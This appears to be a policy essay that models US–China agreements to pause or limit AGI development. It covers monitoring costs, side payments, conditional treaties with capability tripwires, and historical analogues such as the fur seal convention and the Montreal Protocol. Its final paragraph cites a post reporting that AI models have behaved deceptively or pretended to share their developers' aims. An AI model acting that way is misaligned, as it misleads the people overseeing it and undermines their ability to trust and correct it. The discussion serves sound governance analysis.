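An agreement that both states can rely on needs monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring they would be willing to fund. In its model, a leader and a follower agree to pause for 36 months. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader, because it makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap narrows.

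Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could move faster the later it started. The time the follower would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond.

In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, and the rival that keeps to the agreement gets 0.6. If the leader detects the follower's cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.

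Monitoring does not have to be very reliable to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching the follower within 12 months is enough, because its expected payoff from cheating is then

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive monitoring must be to give the same chance of detection. No country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 1.5 points here, so the country with the smaller gain sets the limit for both. At the cost Gan assumes, the two countries can sustain enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a secret programme to catch up. If it cost twice as much, no agreement could start.

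Gan's formulas allow the two countries to value survival and strategic control differently, but the main example gives them the same values. Gan tests only one inequality in stakes, the share of control each country would win in a race. If the leader would win 55% of control rather than half, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, cooperation ends at month 2.9.

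The formulas also cover a case Gan does not test, in which the follower simply cares less about control. In the main example, each country values control at 4 points. If the follower valued it at 3, its gain from the agreement would fall from 1.5 points to 1.35, so it would give up less for monitoring. But it would also be less tempted to cheat, and this matters more. A catch-up time of 4.6 months would then be enough, and cooperation could last until about month 30.

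If the follower valued control at less than about 2.7 points, the agreement would fail for a different reason. The follower would no longer gain by restarting if the leader cheated, so the leader could cheat without fear of retaliation. The unequal version of RAND's game has the same weakness. Moderate indifference makes a state less likely to cheat, but a state that is too indifferent can't deter its rival.

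If the follower saw no risk of catastrophe, no agreement would be possible. The follower's only gain from a pause would be the 0.6 points it saved on development, and it would be more tempted to cheat. Any monitoring it was willing to accept would deter it only if it needed about 54 months to catch up.

Extreme danger can also undermine an agreement by making retaliation too frightening. In Gan's simulation, an all-out race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race. Its threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and from month 10.4 the countries would no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring.

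These dates illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The follower also counts as successful once it overtakes the paused leader, even though the leader still finishes first in the simulation after the pause ends. A follower that cared only about finishing first would therefore have no reason to cheat.

Gan also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and requires only money and staff. If the model included the harm from lost secrecy, the agreement would end sooner, and the state that gained least from it would withdraw first.

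## Paying a state to hold back, and paying for restraint that would have happened anyway

A payment for restraint is additional if the restraint would not have happened without it. Paying a state that cares little about AGI may not be additional, because the state might never have built AGI anyway. If it would have built AGI, then it wants something from frontier development after all and may charge more to hold back.

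The one-sided purchase in the running example assumed this problem away, because the seller was certain to keep building unless its rival paid it to stop. Suppose instead that it would reach the frontier only with probability *q* (not the *q* in Aarne and Petrie's condition, which was a cheater's chance of winning). The buyer then avoids an expected loss of 36*q* points rather than 36. The seller gives up 5.5*q* points in AGI prospects and ordinary benefits, but bears the 1 point of fixed costs even if it would have built nothing. The surplus is therefore

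36*q* − 5.5*q* − 1 = 30.5*q* − 1.

| *q* | Least the seller would accept | Most the buyer would pay | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 36 | 29.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 18 | 14.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 3.6 | 2.05 |
| 0.03 | 1.17 | 1.08 | −0.09 |

Even a small chance that the state would build AGI can thus justify a small payment, and the surplus disappears only when *q* falls to about 0.03. If inspections and lost secrecy reduce the seller's payoff by 10 points rather than 1, *q* would have to be above about 0.33 for any surplus to remain.

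### When only the seller knows its plans

These figures assume that both states know *q*, but a seller usually knows more about its own plans than the buyer does. Suppose the seller has already decided whether to build, but the buyer doesn't know what it decided. A state that was never going to build would accept anything over 1 point, because it bears only the fixed costs. A state that was going to build would want at least 6.5 points. An offer of 4 points would therefore attract only a state that was never going to build.

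To stop a real programme, the buyer has to offer at least 6.5 points and accept that it may be paying a state that has no programme. The offer is worthwhile only if 36*q* is more than 6.5, so *q* must be above 0.18. If *q* is between 0.03 and 0.18, the seller's secrecy prevents a deal that could have benefited both sides.

A buyer that overestimates *q* may agree to a deal that leaves it worse off. Suppose it puts *q* at 0.5 when the seller knows the true figure is 0.05. The buyer would pay up to 18 points, and the seller would accept about 1.3. If they settled halfway, both would think they had done well, but the buyer would have paid about 9.6 points for a reduction in danger worth 1.8. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about Beijing's aims, American negotiators risk making this mistake.

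A state that would not have built AGI can still sell proof that it has no programme. Suppose the buyer fears a secret programme and takes precautions that leave it 4 points worse off. Inspections that found no programme would let the buyer drop those precautions and regain the 4 points, while leaving the seller only 1 point worse off. The buyer would then be paying for information, which is worth much less to it than stopping a real programme.

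### How a state could build AGI without wanting it

The dilemma holds only if a state must want AGI to build it. A state that reaches the frontier as a by-product of its work on applications could have a *q* close to 1 without wanting AGI, so paying it would buy real restraint. If holding back meant losing ordinary benefits worth 20 points rather than 3, the seller would need a payment of at least 23.5 points, and the surplus at a *q* of 1 would fall from 29.5 points to 12.5. The buyer could lower the price by supplying finished models for factories and hospitals, if the seller was willing to depend on its rival for them.

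A country's companies may also want AGI more than its government does, as seems to be the case in China. The companies would keep *q* high whatever the government thought, and the government would be selling its power to stop them. If it could forbid frontier work without compensating them, it might still accept 6.5 points. If it had to compensate them, and they put the chance of AGI at 0.6 rather than 0.05, it would need 34 points, and the buyer would pay at most 36. A government that thought AGI unlikely would also have little reason of its own to police the ban, so the buyer would have to make the payment conditional on enforcement.

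The buyer might also pay now as insurance against the seller later deciding to build. Suppose the seller has no plans to build, but both states see a 30% chance (*q* = 0.3) that it will change its mind during the agreement. The price halfway between their limits is then about 6.7 points. If the seller comes to believe that AGI has a 0.6 chance of arriving, keeping its promise will leave it 34 points worse off, so even the threat of losing the whole payment would not hold it to the deal.

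*Side Payments in World Politics* points out that such payments work only if they are credible, and asks what could make an agreement between states binding. One answer is to pay for a step that takes time to reverse. A state that has closed its frontier laboratories and let their staff move to other work cannot restart immediately. But if a new frontier data centre takes as little as four months to build, the closures might give the buyer little more than a few months' warning.

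### Why a buyer may put off paying

The buyer may not pay even when everybody knows the seller could go ahead. In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, Harstad (2013) considers a tropical forest whose owner could log it and a buyer who wants it left standing. As long as the trees are there, the buyer has what it wants and would rather pay later. If the owner expects a sale soon, it leaves the forest alone, so the buyer sees no need to hurry. If the owner were sure to log, the buyer would pay at once, so the owner would hold off to collect the money.

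An outcome in which the owner is sure to log is therefore unstable, and so is one in which the buyer is sure to pay. In the equilibrium Harstad finds, both act partly at random, so in each period the buyer might pay or the owner might log the forest first, even though both would have gained from a sale.

In the running example, the seller could start frontier work now, which is worth 5.5 points to it, or wait a year in the hope of selling its restraint for 21.25. At its discount rate of 6%, waiting would lose it about 0.33 points. A sale would leave it 14.75 points better off than building, after fixed costs. It therefore waits if the chance of a sale within the year is above about 2% (0.33/14.75), so the buyer can keep it waiting with only a very faint hope of payment.

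Harstad concludes that the owner gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, because the buyer becomes less likely to pay if the price goes up. The owner does gain by making logging more profitable. If frontier work were worth 11 points to the seller in the example and the price stayed the same, the seller would wait only if the chance of a sale were above about 7% a year, so the buyer would have to be more likely to pay.

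A seller may also have to show that it will act if it isn't paid. Harstad describes villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. They received little of the money and retaliated by killing as many as 900 dolphins. A government that wanted payment for not building AGI might similarly launch a large national programme, which is what the buyer most wants to avoid.

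This result depends on the buyer being free not to negotiate. Harstad notes that if the buyer had to bargain, the parties would reach agreement immediately. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but a government can attend a dialogue for years without offering to pay for anything.

### Payments that encourage the threat

Carbon credits for an industrial gas show how sellers can respond to a generous payment. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, and each tonne traps as much heat as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, and companies in rich countries bought the credits to offset their emissions. According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, buyers would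 pay around $140,000 to have a tonne destroyed, 70 times what it cost the factory to burn it.

Öko-Institut (2005), a German research institute, had warned that the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant, and that companies might build factories just to earn them. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) examined data from the projects and found that factories produced significantly less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. The crediting rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. EIA (2010), a campaign group, found two factories whose waste rates rose once credits became available, and several whose yearly refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits.

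So part of the buyers' money went to destroying gas that was made only because they were paying. The credits also let rich countries emit more, so NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* concludes that any gas made to earn credits raised total world emissions. The payments also subsidised extra refrigerant, which lowered its price and discouraged users from switching to alternatives. But Munnings, Leard and Bento point out that a project may also receive fewer credits than it deserves, so the net effect of a crediting scheme depends on whether over-crediting or under-crediting is larger.

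A state could respond to payments for AI restraint in much the same way. Suppose both states can see *q* and always settle halfway between their limits. At a *q* of 0.1, the price is about 2.6 points. If the seller builds data centres and hires researchers until its *q* is 0.5, the price rises to about 10.9, so the preparations earn it 8.3 points. Without a buyer, they would be worth only 2.2 points to it. A seller that could make these preparations for 5 points would do so only if it expected its rival to buy it out.

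The prospect of payment can also discourage a state from restraint it might have accepted unpaid. In a model by Hoel and Schneider, countries that expect to receive transfers have less reason to join an environmental agreement, and the largest stable agreement becomes smaller. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) argues that this result depends heavily on how the model treats the social cost of staying out. Still, a government considering its own limits on dangerous AI would have reason to delay them if it thought a rival might soon pay for them.

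One remedy is to base the payment on the seller's cost of restraint rather than its value to the buyer. A factory that received about $2,000 for each tonne of waste gas it burned would have broken even and had no reason to make more. Schneider proposes another remedy, a strict benchmark for how much waste gas a factory may claim credit for. Both remedies require the buyer to know the seller's costs or normal behaviour, which are easier to establish for a chemical factory than for a national AI programme.

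### The fur seal convention of 1911

In the late nineteenth century, the North Pacific fur seals bred on islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan, but hunters also killed them at sea. According to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, the US government cared about the Alaskan herd partly because it received substantial royalties from the trade in skins. In 1893 an international tribunal ruled that the United States had no right to protect the seals on the high seas from other countries' hunters. The tribunal also wrote rules to preserve the seals, but *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* reports that the rules failed, hunting at sea increased and the population came close to collapse.

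There was therefore little doubt that the hunting would have continued without payment. The hunters were already at work, and no court would stop them. Their governments cared much less about the herd than Washington did. *North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a comment from the time, describes how some of the powers showed little interest in an agreement and others actively opposed one while the United States kept pressing for it.

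In July 1911 the United States, Britain (acting for Canada), Japan and Russia signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. All four banned their citizens from hunting fur seals at sea, except for indigenous people using canoes and traditional methods. In return, the countries with breeding islands shared the skins they took on land. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their yearly catch to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan gave 10% of its much smaller catch to each of the other three.

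Washington also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, which it would recoup from their future skins. It guaranteed each country at least 1,000 skins a year. If it stopped all killing to let the herd recover, it would instead advance each country $10,000 a year, unless the herd fell below 100,000 animals.

These terms dealt with several of the problems above. The hunting countries received cash at the start, so they did not have to rely entirely on American promises. Their later income grew with the herd, which gave them a reason to enforce the ban on their own hunters. The payments didn't depend on how many hunting ships a country had, so no country could earn more by building ships. All four countries refused to import uncertified skins from these herds, which made cheating less profitable. The herd recovered over the following decades, and the convention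 lasted until Japan withdrew during the Second World War.

The sealing governments were mostly being paid to control private hunters, much as a government might be paid to control its AI companies. The obligations ran partly both ways, since Japan was both a buyer and a seller, and the convention's ban on hunting at sea applied to Americans too.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries worried most about the damage and had already used large amounts of these chemicals. Poorer countries used much less but expected to need more as their people bought refrigerators, and China and India at first stayed out. In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund so that rich countries would pay the agreed extra costs to poorer countries of using safer substitutes. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million,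 rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did, every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, and the world has almost stopped making the main chemicals it covers.

The fund paid for the extra cost of switching, whereas HFC-23 factories later received roughly what the reductions were worth to the buyers of their carbon credits. A recipient that could claim only its costs had little to gain by threatening to pollute more. In the running example, a payment based on cost would be about 6.5 points rather than 21.25.

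However, a seller that can hold out for more needs some other reason to accept only its costs. Under the Montreal Protocol, that reason was the threat of trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the payments and the threat depended on each other. It would have seemed unfair to punish a country that had no interest in protecting the ozone layer without offering to cover its costs. The threat was believable because the members had their own reason to restrict trade, which was to keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened not to comply, a largely implicit threat from the parties to restrict its trade was enough.

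Barrett thinks the payments only moved the difficulty of cooperating, from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. A single country buying restraint from its only serious rival would not need others to share the bill, but its allies could still benefit from the purchase without contributing.

### When asymmetry helps to buy cooperation

Barrett set out the theory behind this in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001). Sælen explains in *Side-payments* that the model has rich and poor countries, each of which either pollutes or cuts its pollution. Pollution cuts cost rich countries more, but rich countries also gain more from every cut that anyone makes. Side payments achieve almost nothing if all countries are alike, but if countries are very different, the payments can sustain an agreement that includes all the poor countries and a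 substantial share of the rich ones.

An invented example shows why the rich countries' part in this can be stable. Suppose cutting pollution costs a poor country 3 points, and the cut is worth 0.2 points to that country and 1 point to each of five rich ones. The poor country will not act alone, but would for 2.8 points. Three rich countries can split that price and each still gain a little. If one of the three left, the other two would drop the deal, because they would be paying 2.8 points for a combined benefit of 2, and the country that left would lose the benefit too. The two rich countries that never joined benefit without paying.

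The poor country in this example certainly won't cut its pollution unless somebody pays. According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, Barrett argues that strong asymmetry effectively commits some countries to staying out of any agreement unless they are paid. The rich countries then know that their money is buying cuts that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Among similar countries, a member that pays others to cooperate might do better to leave and wait for the others to pay it.

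Barrett's model only partly resembles the AGI case. Its poor countries care little about the harm from pollution, so they are sure to pollute, which raises *q*. The state in the AGI argument cares little about the prize, which makes it less likely to build and so lowers *q*.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge separately examine differences in the harm countries suffer from pollution and in the cost of cutting it. Without side payments, the agreements they study never include more than three countries when all are alike, and differences between countries hardly change that. With side payments, large differences in harm can support agreements with many members, and one or two badly affected countries can provide the money. Differences in cost help much less. A country with high costs can pay one with low costs to cooperate, but as more countries join, those with low costs have more reason to leave,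 and the money to keep them may not grow. The difference in how much two states want to build AGI resembles a difference in costs, so it can support one state paying another for restraint but might not support paying a dozen.

Economists dispute parts of this theory. Fujita (2006), in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"*, shows that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually does not hold, and Sælen reports that another economist has found errors in the work of Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge. But Sælen's own simulations, based on data about real countries, support the general idea. In them, one or two large emitters can start a climate club that grows to cover much of the world's emissions if the global benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs. The payments would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The simulations assume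 that countries keep their promises.

### Giving up biological weapons without payment

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the following February he extended this to toxins. Nobody paid the country to do this, and no treaty required it. His administration considered the weapons unpredictable and of little military use, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, though it kept researching defences.

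If the Soviet Union had paid for this a month earlier, it would have gained nothing. Yet Soviet analysts could easily have thought the payment worthwhile. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just succeeded after 25 years of effort. Someone judging *q* from the laboratories and stockpiles would have put it close to 1. A country's AI laboratories may be an equally poor guide to what its government would give up.

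The American decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States did not want the weapons, so it lost little by giving them up, but it got little Soviet restraint in return. A state indifferent to AGI might likewise stop without payment and find that its rival had carried on.

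### Known harm, measurable conduct and agreed facts

By 1911 everyone involved could see that the seals were disappearing, and by 1990 scientists had linked the damage to the ozone layer to particular chemicals. Even governments that placed less value on protection could therefore agree on what each treaty was for without having to believe a disputed forecast. With AGI, the forecast is in dispute, and the state selling its restraint may think its rival is paying to prevent something imaginary. It might still take the money, but it would have little reason to watch its own companies carefully.

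The sealing powers could also measure what they were trading. Officials counted the herds and marked the skins, and an umpire could settle disputes about the skins' market value in London. Customs officers and factory records could similarly track ozone-destroying chemicals, although some were smuggled. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to observe, so AI is closer to biological weapons, where work on defences can look much like work on attacks and the convention had no inspectors. Even good measurement would not settle additionality. The HFC-23 factories measured the gas they destroyed, but nobody could measure how much they would have made without the credits.

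The disagreement about AGI also affects which payments would work. As an equivalent of the sealskins, the buyer could offer a share of the wealth its AGI produced. But the seller in the running example puts the chance of AGI at 0.05, so it would need a promise of 130 points to get an expected value of 6.5. The buyer puts the chance at 0.6, so it would expect to give up 78 points, more than twice what the seller's restraint is worth to it. The sealing countries did not disagree in this way about whether there would be skins to share.

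Cash in advance, like the $200,000 that Britain and Japan each received, would avoid this problem. But the political scientist David Victor, cited by Sælen, warns that Western governments will be wary of paying to clean up the energy systems of their main economic competitors, such as China. They would presumably be even warier of paying a military rival, which could spend the money on weapons or on the AI work that the agreement still allowed.

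## Agreements that bind only if AGI comes near

When rivals disagree about whether AGI is coming, it is hard for one to pay the other out of future wealth. But they can agree on limits to frontier development that take effect only after a defined sign that AGI is approaching. A sceptical government expects never to see that sign, so it expects the limits never to apply.

### Different wants and different forecasts

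Lax and Sebenius recommend trading on any difference in what the parties want, as in the Sinai, or in what they expect, as in the sale of a company with disputed prospects. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that the two kinds of trade deserve different treatment. In their first example, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple and Bob two apples for a banana, so she swaps her banana for his apple and both are better off. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third, so they bet their dollars on it.

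The arithmetic is the same in both examples, and all four people expect to gain. But Ann and Bill disagree about oil, so at least one of them is wrong, while Alice can't be mistaken about which fruit she prefers.

In the running example, most of the surplus from the one-sided purchase comes from the two states' different forecasts. If both put the chance of AGI at 0.6, the surplus would fall from 29.5 points to 2.

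Negotiators often exploit such disagreements with a contingent contract, which sets different terms for different outcomes. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a homeowner who doubts a builder's promise to finish in two months. They could agree on a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for finishing late. The builder expects to earn the bonus and the homeowner expects to collect the penalty, so neither has to convince the other. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sports team thinks it has a 10% chance of winning the title, while Jessie, who is negotiating pay with the team, thinks the chance is 60%. By their own estimates, each dollar of bonus for winning the title is worth 60 cents to Jessie and costs the team 10 cents.

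A state buying its rival's restraint could use the same device by promising to pay only if AGI has not arrived when the agreement ends. Suppose it promises 10 points. The seller thinks it has a 95% chance of collecting, so the promise is worth 9.5 points to it, more than its minimum of 6.5. The buyer thinks there is a 40% chance it will have to pay, so it expects to lose 4 points.

This contract also eases the worry that a state with AGI would ignore its old promises, because the buyer owes the payment only if it doesn't have AGI. The contract also tests the seller's sincerity. Lax and Sebenius note that when a company's owner accepts a payment tied to its future results, the buyer becomes more confident in those results. Similarly, a government that claimed to think AGI was far off, but privately expected it soon, would reject a payment that depended on AGI remaining far off.

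### The conditional agreement in numbers

The same approach can produce reciprocal limits. Suppose both states admit inspectors now but limit frontier development only if a trigger is met, and suppose for the moment that the trigger is met exactly when AGI would otherwise arrive. Each state then loses the ordinary benefits *a* only in that case, so its net gain from signing is

*p* × (*D* + *R* − *V* − *a*) − *f*.

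This comes to 0.05 × (60 + 30 − 50 − 3) − 1 = 0.85 points for the low-valuing state and 0.6 × (60 + 30 − 70 − 3) − 1 = 9.2 points for the high-valuing state.

| | Low-valuing state | High-valuing state |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from immediate limits | −2 | 8 |
| Net gain from the conditional agreement | 0.85 | 9.2 |
| Lowest *p* at which it accepts immediate limits | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lowest *p* at which it accepts the conditional agreement | 0.03 | 0.06 |

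Both states now sign without any payment, so this is the strongest answer to the objection. The sceptical state's small *p* reduces most of its expected burdens as well as the agreement's expected benefits. Instead of losing 3 points of ordinary benefits for certain, it expects to lose 0.15.

The difference is greater for a state whose factories and robots depend on frontier work. If the low-valuing state's *a* were 20, immediate limits would leave it 19 points worse off, while the conditional agreement would leave it as well off as before.

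The only burden left is inspection, *f*, which the state bears from the first day because an approaching trigger can't be detected without it. The low-valuing state refuses the agreement if *f* is above 1.85 points, and the true figure could easily be higher.

The states could reduce this burden by making inspection conditional as well. Suppose full inspection takes 5 points from a state's payoff, but light monitoring takes only 1 and the other 4 are lost only after the trigger. The low-valuing state would still gain 0.65 points. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give some reason to think light monitoring is possible. They judge customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images of data centres), on-site inspections and, last, devices built into chips. A state can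 do a good deal of the first two without its rival's cooperation. However, these two methods reveal much more about where the chips are than about what the models running on them can do.

Making an agreement bind only if AGI comes near does little to persuade a state that wants AGI for its own sake, because a government confident of winning an enormous prize is no more willing to stop at the last moment than to stop now. Without payment, the high-valuing state would accept immediate limits only if its *V* were below about 83, and the conditional agreement raises that threshold only to about 85.

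### What an eager offer reveals

Deals that rest on different forecasts have a further problem. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

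Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to trade. In their example, two people consider an even bet of one dollar. A signal numbered from 1 to 5 bears on the outcome, but each person learns only roughly where it falls. If the signal is 3, the first person can tell that it is 3 or 4, and the second that it is 2 or 3. On that evidence, each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning, so they bet if neither thinks further.

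But each can learn something from the other's acceptance. If the signal were 1, the second person would know it exactly and would refuse, because a 1 strongly favours the first. So if the first person learned that the signal was 1 or 2 and the second still accepted, the signal must be 2, which is bad for the first. The first person therefore refuses on "1 or 2", and the second refuses on "4 or 5" for the mirror-image reason. That leaves 3 as the only signal at which both accept. The odds there are even, so neither gains, and if they dislike risk at all they don't bet.

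Private information alone cannot create a trade that everyone accepts if the parties have no other gains left to make and agree on how to interpret evidence. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, found that if two people start with the same beliefs and each knows what kind of evidence the other has, discussing whether to accept a bet reveals enough that they won't both accept it.

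A sceptical government that is offered 21.25 points to stop developing AI should therefore ask why its rival would give so much. For example, American laboratories see what their newest models can do before anyone in Beijing does, and a generous offer might reflect what they have seen. The sceptical government should refuse if the offer persuades it that the chance of AGI is above 0.345, because its own programme would then be worth more than the offer. Raising the offer might only make it more suspicious. The government making the offer should also be wary, because a rival that agrees to stop for little in return may have good evidence that AGI is far off.

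The theorems don't rule out a purchase. They assume that people with the same information hold the same beliefs, but much of the disagreement about AGI is between people who have read the same papers and interpret them differently. Gilboa and colleagues take the huge volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people do hold different beliefs. Morris's *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* examines two people who have different initial beliefs and also private information. Each will bet if the odds are favourable enough, but over some range of odds neither will take either side. A gap as wide as the one between 0.05 and 0.6 might still be enough for a deal, but a narrower one might not, and the evidence about Washington and Beijing suggests a narrower one.

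The conditional agreement, by contrast, gives the sceptical state more reason to sign if it suspects that its rival knows something, because the agreement is worth more to it if AGI is close. If the rival's eagerness persuaded the sceptical state to raise its *p* from 0.05 to 0.20, its gain from signing would rise from 0.85 points to 6.4.

### Whether both would gain under one belief

Gilboa and colleagues propose a test for separating bets from other trades. Everyone involved must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief under which all of them would still prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief, but if no such belief exists, at least one party must be making a mistake.

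The bet on oil fails this test, since there is no single probability at which both Ann and Bill would expect to gain. A deal between people who disagree can still pass. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company and gives it a 90% chance of success, while the investor Barry gives it 30%. He puts up the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit, because he minds risk less than she does. If Barry came to share Agnes's optimism, both would still want the deal, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

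Suppose that the two states in the running example share some belief *p*. The seller of one-sided restraint needs at least 50*p* + 4 points, and the buyer will pay at most 60*p*. Both figures equal 24 when *p* is 0.4, and the buyer's limit is higher only when *p* is above that. A purchase at any price below 24 points therefore fails the test.

| Deal | Low-valuing state gains if the shared *p* is | High-valuing state gains if the shared *p* is | Both gain if the shared *p* is |
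|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided purchase at 21.25 points | below 0.345 | above 0.354 | never |
| One-sided purchase at 30 points | below 0.52 | above 0.50 | between 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Immediate limits with a payment of 5 points | any figure | above 0.45 | above 0.45 |
| Conditional agreement | above 0.03 | above 0.06 | above 0.06 |

The equal split of 21.25 fails only narrowly, and the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But low prices fail the test most clearly, and the original claim was that an indifferent state would sell its restraint at a low price. At a price of 7 points, the seller would gain only if the chance of AGI were below 0.06, and the buyer only if it were above about 0.12, so at least one of them would be making a mistake by agreeing.

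The conditional agreement passes easily because it isn't really a bet. If AGI comes near, both states are glad to have the limits, and if it never does, both have wasted the money they spent on inspection. One state may think AGI is much more likely than the other does, but neither profits at the other's expense if it comes near.

Governments are free to make bets, and a deal that fails the test may still be the best one available. The more practical concern is that a treaty has to last while opinions change. A purchase that depends on disagreement loses its basis as the two governments come to agree, but the conditional agreement would survive if they agreed on almost any estimate that wasn't tiny. The test also assumes that people have definite probabilities in mind, and few officials do about AGI. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may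 be too narrow for people without such probabilities.

### Treaties with a trigger

Several people have proposed agreements of roughly this form. In late 2024 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". Public AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. Existing models could continue as before, as could systems built for a single task, such as finding medicines.

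The group made the case again in the South China Morning Post in 2025, after Washington and Beijing had reduced their tariffs. It noted that some chief executives and academics expected AGI within two or three years while sceptics thought it might take a decade, and argued that a conditional treaty solves this "timing problem". It also suggested that controls on computing power, agreed on equal terms, could replace American chip restrictions. That would be a sizeable concession to Beijing, and its value would not depend on what Chinese leaders thought of AGI.

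These proposals build on what AI companies and researchers call if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, known as a tripwire, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they aren't ready. The main example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The paper recommends such commitments as a compromise between people who think a capability could emerge at any moment and people who doubt that it ever will. The first group expects the commitments to bring important protections soon, and the second expects them to require little beyond some testing. Conditional agreements rest on the same reasoning, but the paper mostly applies it to companies, which face nothing like a rival state's inspectors.

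*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggested six capabilities that might deserve such preparation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every company policy it studied in August 2024 used some kind of capability threshold. The examples included automated AI research, which is probably the closest of them to a sign of approaching AGI.

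The fullest version of the treaty is less conditional than its name suggests, because only the power to pause development would wait for evidence of unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues propose that it cover every model, civilian or military, whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. From the start, developers of these models would have to accept audits of their models, security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much computing their customers used. A sceptical state would therefore face a larger *f* than in the example, particularly for its military systems.

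### Recognising the trigger in time

The article in TIME acknowledges that it will be hard to decide how close to AGI is too close. It suggests that developers could continue general-purpose work if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a standard taken from nuclear reactors. But no existing test can establish such a figure. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI safety institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An inspector who applied the standard strictly might have to stop frontier work at once, which would turn the conditional treaty into an immediate one.

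Computing power would be much easier to measure, but proposals for international agreements have set the threshold from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers would revise the threshold every couple of months because algorithms keep improving. Finke, writing about the conditions for relaxing a treaty, expects this kind of conflict between accuracy and verifiability. He also warns that companies with money at stake would try to meet the letter of a condition regardless of its purpose. If crossing a threshold triggered the agreement, they would try to stay just below it.

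Tests of what models can do are more relevant but easier to dispute. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, a model that fails a test may pass it with different prompts, further training or better tools, and one that passes may have memorised similar tasks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that definitions of intolerable risk are still largely qualitative. Both a sceptical government and a leading one that wanted to keep going could easily argue that an impressive result was not a sign of AGI.

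The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, including one to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done this or nearly done it, and development has continued. Nobody had signed such a commitment, so this is weak evidence about treaties, but it suggests how easily people get used to something that would once have alarmed them.

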